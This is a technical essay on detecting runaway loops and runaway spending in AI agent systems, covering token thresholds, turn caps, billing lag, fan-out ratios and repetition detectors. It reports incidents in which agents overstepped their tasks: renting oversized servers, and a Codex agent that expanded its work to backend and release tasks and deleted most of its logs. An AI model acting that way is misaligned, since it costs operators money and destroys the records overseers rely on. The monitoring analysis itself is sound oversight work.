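A token threshold can work well for a job that runs every night in much the same form. With a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, only about one normal run in a hundred would exceed twice the typical total, though the thirtyfold cases suggest that the real tail is longer. Smékal also found that the absolute spread grew almost in proportion to the average token total, so the threshold should be a multiple of the typical total rather than a fixed number of tokens above it.

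Quadratic growth helps a token threshold catch a stuck conversation sooner. Suppose the healthy conversation with its 100 items is the nightly job, and the threshold is twice its usual 1,010,000 tokens. The stuck conversation would pass that at message 142, only 42 minutes after the healthy one would have finished. But a night with 200 items would legitimately need 4,020,000 tokens, because twice the work takes about four times the input. A threshold scaled in proportion to the work will therefore cause false alarms on large jobs.

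Token use is harder to predict for new tasks. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the problem that used the most tokens averaged about seven million more than the one that used the fewest. Human estimates of difficulty were a weak guide, since 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The agents' own estimates did not help much either. Their correlation with actual token use never exceeded 0.39, and every model's estimates were too low.

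The call count varies just as widely. *TokTier* (2026) reports that one user request to a coding agent leads to 3–5 model calls at the median and 87–103 at the 99th percentile. Zhu and colleagues counted the calls per session that followed from a tool result, and found a median of 15 and a 99th percentile of 1,107. Nobody labelled these sessions as healthy or stuck, so a few of the longest may have been runaways. Still, a threshold of 100 calls would interrupt more than a tenth of the sessions.

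A change in settings can matter more than any of the differences between reruns. Smékal found that moving from low to maximum thinking effort raised the average cost nearly fivefold, and that shortening the task description to a brief user story raised it by 13% on one task and 115% on another. A new harness can instead reduce usage. When Mao and colleagues added a history-summarising step to their street-view agents, the planning model's token use fell by 57–61% with broadly similar results. An operator who kept the old threshold after such a change would wait much longer for an alarm.

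The threshold can be adjusted to the task. Smékal's predictor had a typical error of 161% when it had no runs of a new task to use, and a single cheap run of that task reduced the error to 36%. Ouyang and colleagues' forecasts update as a run proceeds. On the SWE-bench tasks with GPT-5.4, their average error fell from 144,000 tokens at the start to 80,000 for updates after completed calls. In a replay of 288 recorded runs, stopping rules based on these forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than fixed budgets, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The replay did not check whether the runs had solved their tasks. The most useful evidence for the updates included two measures other than token counts, the number of items left in the agent's plan and the number of calls without progress.

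Token thresholds still miss loops that use few tokens. The nine-day relay in *Agents of Chaos* used about 60,000 tokens, while GPT-5.4 averaged 50,600 per exam-style question from the MMLU-Pro benchmark in tests by Ouyang and colleagues. A threshold low enough to catch the relay would also stop a good deal of ordinary question answering.

### Loops with no effective bound

One can also check an agent's code for runaway loops before it uses any tokens. Hou and colleagues searched agent projects for unbounded loops with a tool that translates code from any of eight agent frameworks into a common description of its loops, calls and limits. The tool then works out which parts can trigger which others, looks for cycles that reach a costly call or lengthen the history, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. Manual review confirmed 68 of its 74 alerts. The loops behind the other six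 had limits that were hard to trace, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

Of the 68 failures, 17 were retries with no limit, 16 were repeated tool calls, 14 were conversations between agents and 9 were cycles in a workflow. In 7 cases messages re-entered the loop that had produced them, and the remaining 5 involved delegation, evaluation or the program that runs the agent. All 68 lacked a strong bound, partly by definition, because the reviewers confirmed a case only if no strong bound covered the repeated path. A more informative finding is that in 26 cases the programmers had provided an exit that depended on the model's own output.

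One confirmed case comes from a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a short message asking for real output and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. The message is only a few tokens long, so the input hardly grows. If the history is 10,000 tokens and each attempt adds 10, the input to call 100 is 10,990 tokens, about 10% more than the input to the first. Even the quadratic phase would be almost unnoticeable, and a growth criterion on input per window would never be met.

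The study excludes loops whose only fault is a lack of progress, so the stuck conversation would pass inspection if it had a limit of 200 messages, even though its agents could still ask each other for confirmation 200 times.

### Caps on turns

The usual protection is a hard cap. The agent loop in OpenAI's *running agents*, for example, raises an error if the number of turns exceeds a set maximum. A cap guarantees that the run ends whatever the model does, even if nobody knows whether the run was healthy.

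A divergence criterion has to distinguish runaway runs from runs that are merely long. In signal temporal logic, a cap of M turns corresponds to "eventually, the call count is at least M", which any sufficiently long run satisfies. The step limit in LangGraph, a framework for building agents from connected steps, has the same ambiguity. Its publisher, LangChain, tells developers that an unexpected stop at the limit probably means their program contains a cycle, but also that "complex graphs may hit the default limit naturally".

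Raising a cap shows how many of the stopped runs were merely slow. Smékal first limited runs to 60 turns, which stopped 112 of them. When he ran the same settings again with a limit of 120, 108 of the 112 completed. Mao and colleagues raised the limit from 40 steps to 80 for 13 of their street-view models, and the share of runs that used up their steps without giving an answer fell from 19.1% to 7.4%. Nine of the 13 models also scored higher on each of the two sets of locations. If the original caps had defined runaway, most of the runs they stopped would have been false positives.

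Caps also distort a tester's data. A run cut off at turn 60 has a call count of 60, whether it was one turn from finishing or would have continued for a month. Smékal noticed that the lower limit mostly cut off runs with sparse task descriptions, because these needed more turns, so leaving it in place would have biased the comparison. A tester looking for runaway loops should therefore set the cap well above the range of call counts used to distinguish runs.

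An operator worries instead about whether the cap covers the loop at all. Hou and colleagues warn that a limit on an inner agent call does not necessarily bound an outer cycle that keeps making such calls. The turn limit in Anthropic's toolkit counts only turns in which the model uses a tool. Suppose a separate program relays messages between the analyst and the checker, and each agent replies with text alone. Each reply then completes a run with zero tool-use turns, so even a limit of one never applies, and the exchange can continue indefinitely unless the relay program has its own limit.

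## Spending

Token counts and turn caps cover only model calls. An agent that can also query a paid database or rent a server may incur most of its costs from those services, which are measured in units such as searches and server-hours that cannot be added to tokens. Money is a common unit for all of them. It also measures harm more directly, since the operator has to pay the bill whatever caused it.

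Spending can pay for useful work as well as waste. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, tried to separate the two after coding agents spent an evening debugging a badly designed set of tests. The test servers cost $180, of which failed jobs accounted for about $52, or about $60 with cancelled jobs included. But many of the successful jobs had run only because earlier failures forced another change to the code, so Meiklejohn estimated that most of the $180 was wasted in practice.

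### From tokens to dollars

Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, gives the usual formula for the cost of a model call:

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000,

with prices in dollars per million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anhaia lists $3 for input and $15 for output. At those prices, the first 100 calls of the invented stuck conversation, which read 1,010,000 tokens and write 20,000, cost $3.33. The healthy conversation costs exactly the same. The nine-day relay in *Agents of Chaos* would have cost at most 90 cents, if its 60,000 tokens include everything the agents read and wrote. No sensible spending alarm would catch that.

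The same activity can cost very different amounts depending on caching. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price and the cache works perfectly, the 100 calls cost 66 cents instead of $3.33. A long pause can remove the discount. At call 1,000, with a history of 200,000 tokens, the next message costs about 6 cents if the history is still in the cache and 60 cents if it is not. Anhaia's formula underestimates the cost when caching is on and the input count excludes cached tokens, as in Claude Code's logs. It gives 36 cents for the 100 calls, a little over half the true cost.

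Price changes have a similar effect over longer periods. Logan Kelly, whose company Waxell sells controls for agents, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. As prices fall, a fixed dollar threshold lets a loop run longer before the alarm goes off. If token use doubles while the price halves, spending does not grow. An operator can avoid this by costing every run from one fixed price list, but the result is a weighted token count that may be far from the actual bill.

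Under a flat subscription, a loop adds nothing to the bill until it reaches a usage limit. A model running on the operator's own computer has no price per token, so a loop there can continue for months at only the cost of electricity. Prepaid credit stops a loop when the credit runs out, unless the account refills automatically. With automatic refills, the card shows a series of equal charges, and accelerating spending appears only as shorter gaps between them. The balance repeatedly falls and jumps back up, so an oscillation criterion applied to it would flag every customer who uses the service regularly.

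Strictly speaking, spending is a state variable only if it can affect the run, for example by reaching a budget limit or emptying the account. Otherwise, the agents' next messages don't depend on how much the run has cost.

### The $47,000 conversation

The best-known spending story about agents dates from 2025. As ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises it, a team deployed four agents to research market data. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the exchange continued unnoticed for eleven days. The reported bill was $47,000. The weekly costs give the following growth, with g as the number of doublings since the previous week:

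| Week | Cost | Growth factor | g | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $127 | | | $127 |
| 2 | $891 | 7.0 | 2.81 | $1,018 |
| 3 | $6,240 | 7.0 | 2.81 | $7,258 |
| 4 | $18,400 | 2.9 | 1.56 | $25,658 |

A rule that requires two successive doublings would have triggered after week 3, with $7,258 spent. The earlier growth criterion requires g ≥ 0.5 in four consecutive windows, which takes five weekly readings, so it would not have triggered before the team stopped the agents in week 4.

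These weekly figures do not match the story's total or its dates. They add up to $25,658, which is $21,342 short of $47,000. Server costs would not explain the difference if Anhaia is right that the whole $47,000 was spent on model calls. If the loop ended on the last day of week 4, it began on day 18, after the first sevenfold rise.

A single loop would be unlikely to produce this curve. Once two agents have filled their context windows, every call costs about the same, and the rate of spending levels off unless they exchange messages faster or more loops start. The $47,000 total is at least possible. At Anhaia's prices, a call that reads a full 200,000-token window costs about 60 cents, so two agents making about five calls a minute between them would spend that much in eleven days.

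The evidence for the story is thin. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* identifies Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published the story. Anhaia traces it to a post on the blogging site Medium, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. A condensed repost by Data Party THU, *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, keeps the first-person voice and the figures for the first and last weeks. Neither the repost nor ZenML's summary includes an invoice or a trace. ZenML also warns that the original promotes GetOnStack, a product meant to prevent such failures. Retellings differ on how the team found out: Anhaia says they learned from the monthly invoice, and RapidFlow Automation says from a dashboard. The weekly figures are usable as an arithmetic exercise, but they are poor evidence of how spending grows in a real loop.

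### A $50,000 hour

A much faster case comes from *AI Risk and Resilience*, a report by Google's security company Mandiant. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells the case from that coverage in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An agent at a financial-services company was reconciling anomalies in the company's accounts when it came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent disrupted live transactions.

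That is about $3.33 a call. At Anhaia's prices, $3.33 would buy 1.1 million input tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold. The agent must therefore have used a more expensive model or other paid services, but Churchill does not specify which. The company is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the figures. Mandiant does sell security services, but it has less reason to invent a loop than a start-up that sells protection against loops.

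If the agent made its calls at an even pace over a full hour, it spent about $833 a minute. A rule that requires two successive doublings would probably miss this spending at any window length. Spending jumps once and then stays level, so g is very high in one window and close to zero in the next. The rule might trigger by chance if the loop started late in a window, because the next full window would then cost at least twice as much as the partial one.

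The doubling rule can also miss slow growth when windows are too short. Spending that grows smoothly by a factor of seven a week grows by a factor of only 1.32 a day, so it never doubles from one day to the next. With three-day windows, the rule would go off after nine days, with about $237 spent instead of $7,258. The growth threshold therefore has to change with the window length. Very short windows also pick up the daily routine. In an office where people start work between seven and nine, hourly spending may well double twice every morning.

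A threshold on the amount spent per window copes better with sudden jumps. Suppose an alarm goes off when a window costs more than ten times the normal amount, and both systems normally spend $127 a week at an even pace. Assuming smooth growth in the slow case, the results are:

| Window | Four-week series | Accounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Week | End of week 3, $7,258 spent | End of that week, $50,000 spent |
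| Hour | Day 13, about $630 spent | End of the clock hour, up to $50,000 spent |
| Minute | First call that costs over 13 cents | Within a minute, at most about $830 spent |

Only the one-minute window reliably limits the damage in the fast case. But in the slow case, any call that read more than about 42,000 tokens would set off its alarm, so there would probably be a false alarm in the first week. An alarm with such a short window also needs a minimum spend, such as $50, below which it doesn't go off.

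Long windows have the opposite weakness, because they dilute a burst. If the accounting agent had normally spent $6,000 a week, the loop would have raised that week's total to $56,000, and the weekly alarm would not have gone off. Using several windows at once adds little overhead and also covers loops of intermediate speed. freeCodeCamp mentions a coding-agent loop from July 2025 that cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. If the loop spent at a steady rate, an hourly window would have limited the loss to between $3,200 and $10,000.

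### Late bills

All of this assumes the operator knows each window's cost when the window ends, but cloud billing data arrives later. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, updates the data in its budget tool up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart, according to AWS documentation quoted by Kelly. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails Built for Human-Speed Mistakes* (2026) puts the lag in AWS's cost data at up to 24 hours.

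If a loop spends s dollars a minute, the window lasts w minutes and the data arrive D minutes late, the operator can lose up to

s × (w + D)

before the alarm goes off. At $833 a minute, a one-minute window and a 24-hour delay allow a loss of about $1.2 million. Shortening the window from an hour to a minute would save less than $50,000 of that. Once the window is much shorter than the delay, only faster data make a real difference.

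Faster data are easy to get for model calls, because the provider returns token counts with each response and a program can convert them to dollars immediately. But this estimate leaves out servers and other purchases. Kelly gives the example of Helicone, a monitoring tool that can limit spending over windows as short as 60 seconds, but only for calls to model providers. For servers, InfoQ recommends watching the requests to create them, which AWS's activity log records within minutes. The operator then has to estimate the cost from the type of server requested.

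A limit can also apply before the money is spent. Churchill proposes checking a budget and a call-rate cap before every paid action and refusing any call that would exceed either. Kelly argues that each run should have its own budget. If several agents share an account-wide limit, one runaway agent can stop all the others.

### Large bills without a loop

In May 2026 an agent tried to join DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the episode from the network members' point of view. The agent's operator had asked it to index the network and given it access to AWS. According to InfoQ, the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment, to scan the network at 20 gigabits a second. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month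 server would have been enough. The operator shut the agent down after about a day, when charges appeared on the credit card. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

An agent can, in a single step, make the costly mistake of renting servers that are far too large. The servers then cost the same amount every hour, even when the agent's log shows no further actions. This case was also partly a loop, because the operator blamed the agent for deploying the same setup many times, which duplicated everything in it. Neither InfoQ nor Kelly separates the cost of the servers' size from the cost of the duplication. Kelly points out that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements, and that nobody knows whether the operator had set budget alerts.

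Other large expenses involved no loop. AgentRisk (2026), a list of incidents, includes an agent that sent $250,000 instead of $4 from a cryptocurrency wallet. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10–15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them for model calls, and the agency was charged $14,000 for a single day. ZenML's summary also includes a system that cost $1,350 a day instead of the planned $30 because each request loaded 45,000 tokens of documentation and other text instead of 1,000.

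Spending can also rise because people find a tool useful. Cockroach Labs, a database company, reports that the share of Uber's 5,000 engineers using Claude Code rose from 32% to 84% between December 2025 and March 2026. By April, Uber had used up its AI budget for the year. Uber's total spending could have met a growth criterion even if no agent was stuck.

An operator can separate some of these cases by treating spending as the number of paid actions multiplied by their average cost. The accounting agent made 15,000 calls at about $3.33 each, while the wallet agent made one payment of $250,000. In the system that loaded too much text, the number of requests could stay as planned while each one cost 45 times too much. A loop usually raises the number of actions, and an oversized purchase raises the average cost. But stolen keys and a growing user base also raise the number of actions, so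 a sharp rise does not establish that agents are triggering one another.

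## Message rates and fan-out

To tell whether agents are triggering one another, an operator needs to know what set off each action. Message logs can help because they usually record the sender, recipient and time, and often the earlier message or task that prompted the new one. From these logs, the operator can calculate the message rate (how often messages appear) and the fan-out ratio (how many new messages each one triggers).

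### Rates for an agent, a pair and a population

An agent's message rate is the number of messages it sends in a window, divided by the window's length. The rate of a pair counts only what two given agents send each other, and the population rate counts everything. The same definitions work for model calls and new tasks. (A post in a channel with ten readers is one message sent but ten received, so whoever writes the criterion has to pick one of these counts and keep to it.)

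Suppose 100 agents each send one message a minute, spread evenly over the 4,950 possible pairs, so that each pair exchanges a message about every 50 minutes. If two of the agents get stuck answering each other and send five messages a minute each, the rate for that pair rises about 500-fold, but the total rate rises only from 100 to 108 messages a minute, which is easy to miss.

A population rate can also be high because there are many agents. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, Steinberger ran 100 copies of Codex at once for 30 days, and they made 7.6 million requests. That averages 176 requests a minute in total, or 1.8 per copy. The accounting agent that Mandiant described made more than 250 calls a minute by itself. The rates per agent differ by a factor of about 140, although the population rates are similar.

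### Three cases of a branching process

The fan-out ratio R is the average number of new messages that one message triggers. Call the message that starts a chain generation 0, its replies generation 1, the replies to those generation 2, and so on. If R stays the same throughout, generation n contains Rⁿ messages on average, and the whole chain contains

1 + R + R² + R³ + …

messages. When R is below 1, this sum equals 1 / (1 − R). At R = 0.9, a chain averages 10 messages in total and then dies out. At R = 1.1, generation 20 is on average about 6.7 times the size of generation 0, the chain has produced 64 messages by then, and the expected total has no limit.

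When R is exactly 1, the average generation neither grows nor shrinks, and whether the loop stops depends on how much the number of replies varies between messages. If every message gets exactly one reply, as in the stuck conversation, the rate never grows and the loop never ends. If half the messages get two replies and half get none, R is also 1, but every chain eventually dies out. Only 14% of these chains reach generation 10, and about 2% reach generation 100.

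Variation in the number of replies also matters when R is above 1. If 55% of messages get two replies and the rest get none, R is 1.1, but 82% of chains still die out. A tester who tries such a starting condition only once will therefore probably see nothing wrong.

Fan-out helps a tester's search because it gives a signal before any loop becomes endless. If outside messages arrive at a rate of *a* per minute and the fan-out *R* is below 1, the total rate settles at *a* / (1 − *R*). If a change to the agents' instructions raises *R* from 0.5 to 0.9, each outside message leads to 10 messages in total instead of 2, and the tester can see that the system is closer to the boundary at *R* = 1.

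In the false alarm that led to the relay experiment in *Agents of Chaos*, a user kept prompting two agents to write more. If the user wrote one message in every five, the same formula gives an R of 0.8, and the exchange would have stopped soon after the user did. The owner could have learned this from the fan-out ratio but not from the message rate.

R has no units of time, so a growing chain can be fast or slow. If a reply takes τ minutes on average, the growth in doublings per window of w minutes is roughly

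g = (w / τ) × log₂ R.

With ten-minute windows and replies after one minute, R = 1.1 gives a g of about 1.4, far above the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier growth criterion. If the agents communicate by email and reply after an hour, the same R gives a g of 0.02. They would need an R of 8 to reach the threshold.

### Loops with a flat rate

The relay between Ash and Flux used about 60,000 tokens over at least nine days, or at most roughly 280 tokens an hour. If each message used 200 tokens, the agents exchanged about 300 messages, one every 43 minutes. OpenClaw, the software that ran them, also prompts each agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention. Two agents would have four scheduled turns an hour, nearly three times the relay's message rate, although *Agents of Chaos* reports that scheduled tasks often failed to start. A rate alarm set low enough to catch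 the relay would also go off for two idle agents.

Flat loops can also be much faster. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, describes an agent that asked for an authorisation that was not in its goal or plan. It repeated itself four or five times a minute from 3am to 9am, or 1,440 to 1,800 times in total, with no growth in the rate. The user had turned on Codex's goal mode. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* explains that this mode restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, so each turn triggers exactly one more by design. Relux Works examined an archive of 3,808 sessions, and the 52 with goal mode used half of all input tokens, though some of them may have been doing long and useful work.

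A timer can keep a process going even when R is zero. In *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, another forum user reports that a background feature wrote about one summary a minute for long periods, apparently without any request. If a timer started each summary, no summary triggered the next, and the 572 summaries would count as separate chains of length one in a fan-out analysis.

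| Case | Rate | New events triggered by each event |
|---|---|---|
| Relay in *Agents of Chaos* | About 1.4 messages an hour, at 200 tokens each | 1 |
| Background summaries | About 1 a minute | 0, if a timer started them |
| Overnight goal loop | 4–5 messages a minute | 1 |
| Steinberger's 100 agents | 176 requests a minute, 1.8 per agent | Unknown |
| Accounting agent | Over 250 calls a minute | About 1, if each failure led to one new attempt |

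No threshold on the population rate separates Steinberger's planned work from the other four cases. A threshold on the rate per agent would do better but would still miss the relay and the summaries.

One could also measure depth, the number of generations since the last message from outside. It grows without limit in any loop where each message gets one reply, even if the replies arrive slowly. The relay would have reached a depth of about 300. But the healthy conversation with 100 open items reaches a depth of 100 before it finishes, so a depth limit has the same weakness as a cap on turns.

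### Estimating the ratio from links

If each message in a trace links to the one it answers, R can be estimated by averaging the number of replies per message, but in a finished trace this average depends only on the number of messages. Every message except the first has one parent, so a trace of N messages has N − 1 links and an average of (N − 1) / N, which is just below 1 for a long trace. The average is 0.99 for two agents that exchange 100 messages, for a manager that hands out 99 tasks at once, and for a cascade that somebody stopped at 100 messages.

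The average is misleading because it includes messages that have not had time to trigger anything. A chain that doubles from 1 message to 64 has 127 messages and 126 links, so the average is 0.99. Leaving out the last generation as a source gives 126 links from 63 messages, which is the correct ratio of 2. During a run, an operator can take all the messages from a set period, wait long enough for replies and then count the replies. The wait has to suit the loop, because a wait of ten minutes would have missed most of the replies in the relay and put R close to zero.

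The estimate is also noisy. If the number of replies per message has a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 100 messages gives R with a standard error of 0.1. An estimate of 1.0 would be compatible with both 0.9, where message volume shrinks on average, and 1.1, where it grows. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes 2,500 messages, more than most conversations contain.

Agents with different roles need separate ratios. Suppose a manager sends three new tasks for every report it receives, and workers send a report for 30% of their tasks. Each report then leads to an average of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new reports, so the work dies out. Averaging the two ratios would give 1.65 and wrongly suggest growth. The product around the loop determines whether the work grows, as with the two pricing rules for the fly book. If the workers started reporting on 40% of their tasks, the product would be 1.2 and the work would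 grow.

### Several causes, or none on record

Many messages have more than one cause. Suppose three agents share a channel, and in every round each agent posts one message responding to the other two's latest posts. Each post has two parents and two children, so counting links gives an R of 2. But the number of messages stays at three per round, so the true R is 1. Giving each parent half the credit for a child corrects this, because every new message then counts once.

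Splitting the credit for a reply equally between two messages does not show which message was necessary. If either one alone would have produced the reply, removing the other changes nothing, and the half credit is only an accounting convention. A tester can delete a message and rerun the simulation several times to see whether the reply still appears, but an operator cannot.

Sometimes the link exists but leads to an unexpected recipient. In one of the attempts to induce a loop in *Agents of Chaos*, Flux mistook its own Discord posts for those of a second copy of itself and answered them for about six minutes before ending the exchange. The message rate between Ash and Flux would leave out this loop, because Flux was both sender and recipient.

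Shared files cause more serious gaps. If one agent edits a plan and another checks the plan on a schedule, the log records a timer as the trigger for the second agent's next message, and the first agent has sent no message. The two appear to act independently, even if they have been reacting to each other's edits for a week. During the relay, Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. A log that links each turn to whatever woke the agent would show unconnected timer events, while one that links each message to the message it answers would show a chain.

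A program could fix this by recording every version of a file and linking each reader to the last writer. But an agent may read dozens of files in a turn and act on only one of them, so this would create far too many links.

Links can also be missing because work moves outside what the log covers. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a forum user describes an agent starting programs that made their own model calls, none of which appeared in Codex's request log. Users in *Sub Agent Limit Bug* could no longer see sub-agents after the main agent had moved on, and were unsure whether idle ones were still running.

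One advantage of counts over measures of content is that nobody needs to read the messages. In *Regression* (2026), the GitHub user ignatremizov complained that Codex had begun to encrypt the messages between its agents, which removed the readable record of their tasks. An operator can still calculate message rates if the sender, recipient and time remain visible, and the fan-out ratio if parent links are also available.

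### Retries and backlogs

If a share p of an agent's attempts fail and each failure triggers one retry, then R = p and a task takes 1 / (1 − p) attempts on average, or 10 if nine in ten attempts fail. If the cause of the failure is permanent, as the accounting agent's corrupted value may have been, p is 1 and the retries never end.

If each failure leads to two alternative attempts, R is 2p, and the number of attempts grows when more than half fail. This may have happened in Codex in June 2026, when some users lost their entire usage allowance after a single message. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) describes failed tasks that kept retrying and branching into new paths. OpenAI found several overlapping causes, including repeated background retries, faulty task splitting and automatic code reviews that ran too often. The usage records also included requests that the system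 had delayed or never completed, so the measured rate did not match the work done.

Retries also multiply when several layers of a system each have their own. If a tool, the agent that calls it, the agent's manager and the scheduling program each allow three attempts, one request can lead to 3⁴ = 81 calls at the bottom, although each layer's log shows a limit of only three. Vaughan (2026), in *Token Budget Overruns*, summarises a catalogue by Khan of 63 incidents in which agents overran their token budgets. The catalogue has eight categories, including retry amplification and leaks through delegation.

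A common remedy is to double the waiting time after every failure. An agent that waits 1 minute, then 2, then 4, and so on makes only ten retries in the first day. R is still 1 and the loop never ends, but its rate falls towards zero, so an operator may not mind it.

Retries on a fixed schedule can make the population rate oscillate. Suppose a service fails and 100 agents all retry it at the same moment, every five minutes. Counted in one-minute windows, the retries are 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 and so on. Counted in five-minute windows, they are 100 every time, which hides the oscillation. The window must therefore be clearly shorter than the period of the oscillation, which isn't known in advance.

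Averages over a run can also hide a repeated cycle. The forum post *GPT-5.6* reports 25,000 calls with no results in a session that restarted 76 times, or about 330 calls per restart. Its author suspected a program that kept losing its context and trying again. In such a session, the number of calls since the last restart would repeatedly rise and return to zero.

An agent's backlog, the number of messages waiting for it, can oscillate even when the total across agents is constant. Suppose a writer sends 40 drafts to an editor, who marks them all and sends them back for revision, and this cycle repeats. The writer's backlog goes 40, 0, 40, 0 while the editor's goes 0, 40, 0, 40. Either backlog would meet a criterion for oscillation, but their sum would not, because it is always 40.

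The same readings could come from a healthy team that receives 40 new drafts every cycle and finishes each after one edit. The links distinguish the two teams, because the depth of each draft stops at 2 in the healthy team and keeps rising in the other. A rising depth could still mean that the drafts improve with each revision.

### Planned parallel work

Large bursts are now ordinary in agent use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of the Codex users studied run three or more agents at once at some point each week. In *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, Willison (2026) gave the same game-making prompt to one of Anthropic's models and to a Codex mode that makes heavy use of sub-agents, and the Codex mode produced a much better game. Growth over months is also normal, as at Uber. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI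 is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measured the value of the usage by OpenAI's researchers. With monthly windows, this roughly monthly doubling would meet the growth criterion for as long as it lasted.

A planned burst differs from a cascade in its shape. If a manager hands out 40 tasks, receives 40 results and writes one summary, the generations contain 1, 40, 40 and 1 messages. Each is 40, 1 and 0.025 times the size of the one before. In a cascade that goes 1, 3, 9, 27, the ratio is 3 every time. So a criterion could be:

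always, for three successive generations, the ratio is at least 1.1.

The cascade meets this criterion with a robustness of 1.9, and the planned job fails it with −1.075, even though the planned job's first step is much larger. The number of generations has to exceed the depth of any planned hierarchy, because the criterion as written would also be met by a manager with five team leaders who each direct five workers, with each worker starting five subtasks.

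This criterion would miss an agent that starts far too many tasks in one step. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes what may be such a case. On 10 July 2026, a Codex user asked the agent to check a product's interface. It reportedly started 826 child tasks, switched to a more expensive model and moved on to backend infrastructure, audits and release work, at an estimated cost of $78,000. The run is unconfirmed because the user is anonymous and Cross's article appears to be the only account.

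The figures are hard to reconcile. Local counters logged about 147.9 billion tokens for just 104 of the tasks. At the average price in Steinberger's bill, those tokens would have cost about $319,000, four times the estimate for all 826 tasks. At the lower price that daily.dev estimates for his agents without their fast mode, the same tokens would have cost about $74,000, which leaves almost nothing of the estimate for the other 722 tasks. The counters may also have counted some tokens more than once.

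Even if the total of 826 is right, it is not enough to calculate the fan-out ratio, R. The original task could have started all 826 directly, making R 826 for one generation and then zero. If every task had started two more, the total would have passed 826 in the ninth generation. With an R of 1.1, it would have taken about 46 generations. Cross blames the lack of a limit on recursion depth or on the number of steps. A depth limit would have stopped a long chain but not an agent that started every task itself. According to Cross, the agent deleted most of its logs, so the parent links needed to calculate R may be gone.

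Similar doubts apply to a June 2026 Codex bug report summarised in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026). The report lists 632 entries for session loops within one second and 248 sessions over two days. There are more entries than sessions, so an entry cannot simply mean a new agent, and 248 sessions in two days is only about five an hour. Even so, the user's weekly allowance ran out 20 to 50 times faster than with a single agent. Codex now instructs the model by default not to start sub-agents unless the user asks.

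A cap on the number of sub-agents would limit both kinds of runaway, but ordinary jobs can use hundreds of them. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a forum user compares two similar jobs, one with 360 sub-agents and one with 352. The first used 2.6 times as many tokens, which the user attributes to each sub-agent starting with a copy of the main agent's long history. A cap of 300 would have interrupted both jobs, and the sub-agent counts would not have shown which job used far more tokens.

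An agent loop can use many tokens without creating many sub-agents. rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. In that run, 22 long-lived sub-agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, an average of about 106 million each.

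## Repetition

Repetition distinguishes a run in which an agent takes the same action a thousand times from one in which it takes a thousand different actions, even when both have the same message rate, fan-out ratio and depth. It is the simplest measure that depends on what agents write and do, since a program only has to compare each step with earlier ones, not judge whether any step was useful.

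### What counts as a repeat

A call repeats exactly if the agent requests the same tool with the same arguments as before. A stricter definition also requires the same result. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, describe step t by the pair

x(t) = (call, result)

and count the step as a repeat if x(t) = x(i) for some earlier step i. They ignore spacing and the order of arguments, but the two results have to match byte for byte. Text can repeat without any tool calls. A stretch of text has period p if each token is the same as the one p tokens earlier.

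Two messages can count as near-repetitions if they share most of their words, if a few edits turn one into the other, or if their embeddings are close together. For agents that operate a computer with a mouse, the detector in *CANDID* (2026) groups clicks by screen area, so nearby clicks count as the same.

Each definition gives several signals. The total number of repeats is a counter, and the share of recent steps that are repeats is bounded, so neither suits a growth criterion. Many detectors use the streak, the number of matching steps in a row, which drops back to 1 when the agent does something new. A typical criterion is "eventually, the streak is at least 4", and its robustness is the longest streak minus 4.

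Chen and colleagues tested agents on CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks. With its full history in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-8B repeated at least one call and result in 29.0% of runs. When the harness replaced older history with a summary, the share rose to 57.3%. To find out why, the researchers took 300 points at which the model was about to act and sampled its next action with the record of its latest completed call either kept or deleted. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Changing how the harness compacts history will therefore probably change the number of repetition alarms.

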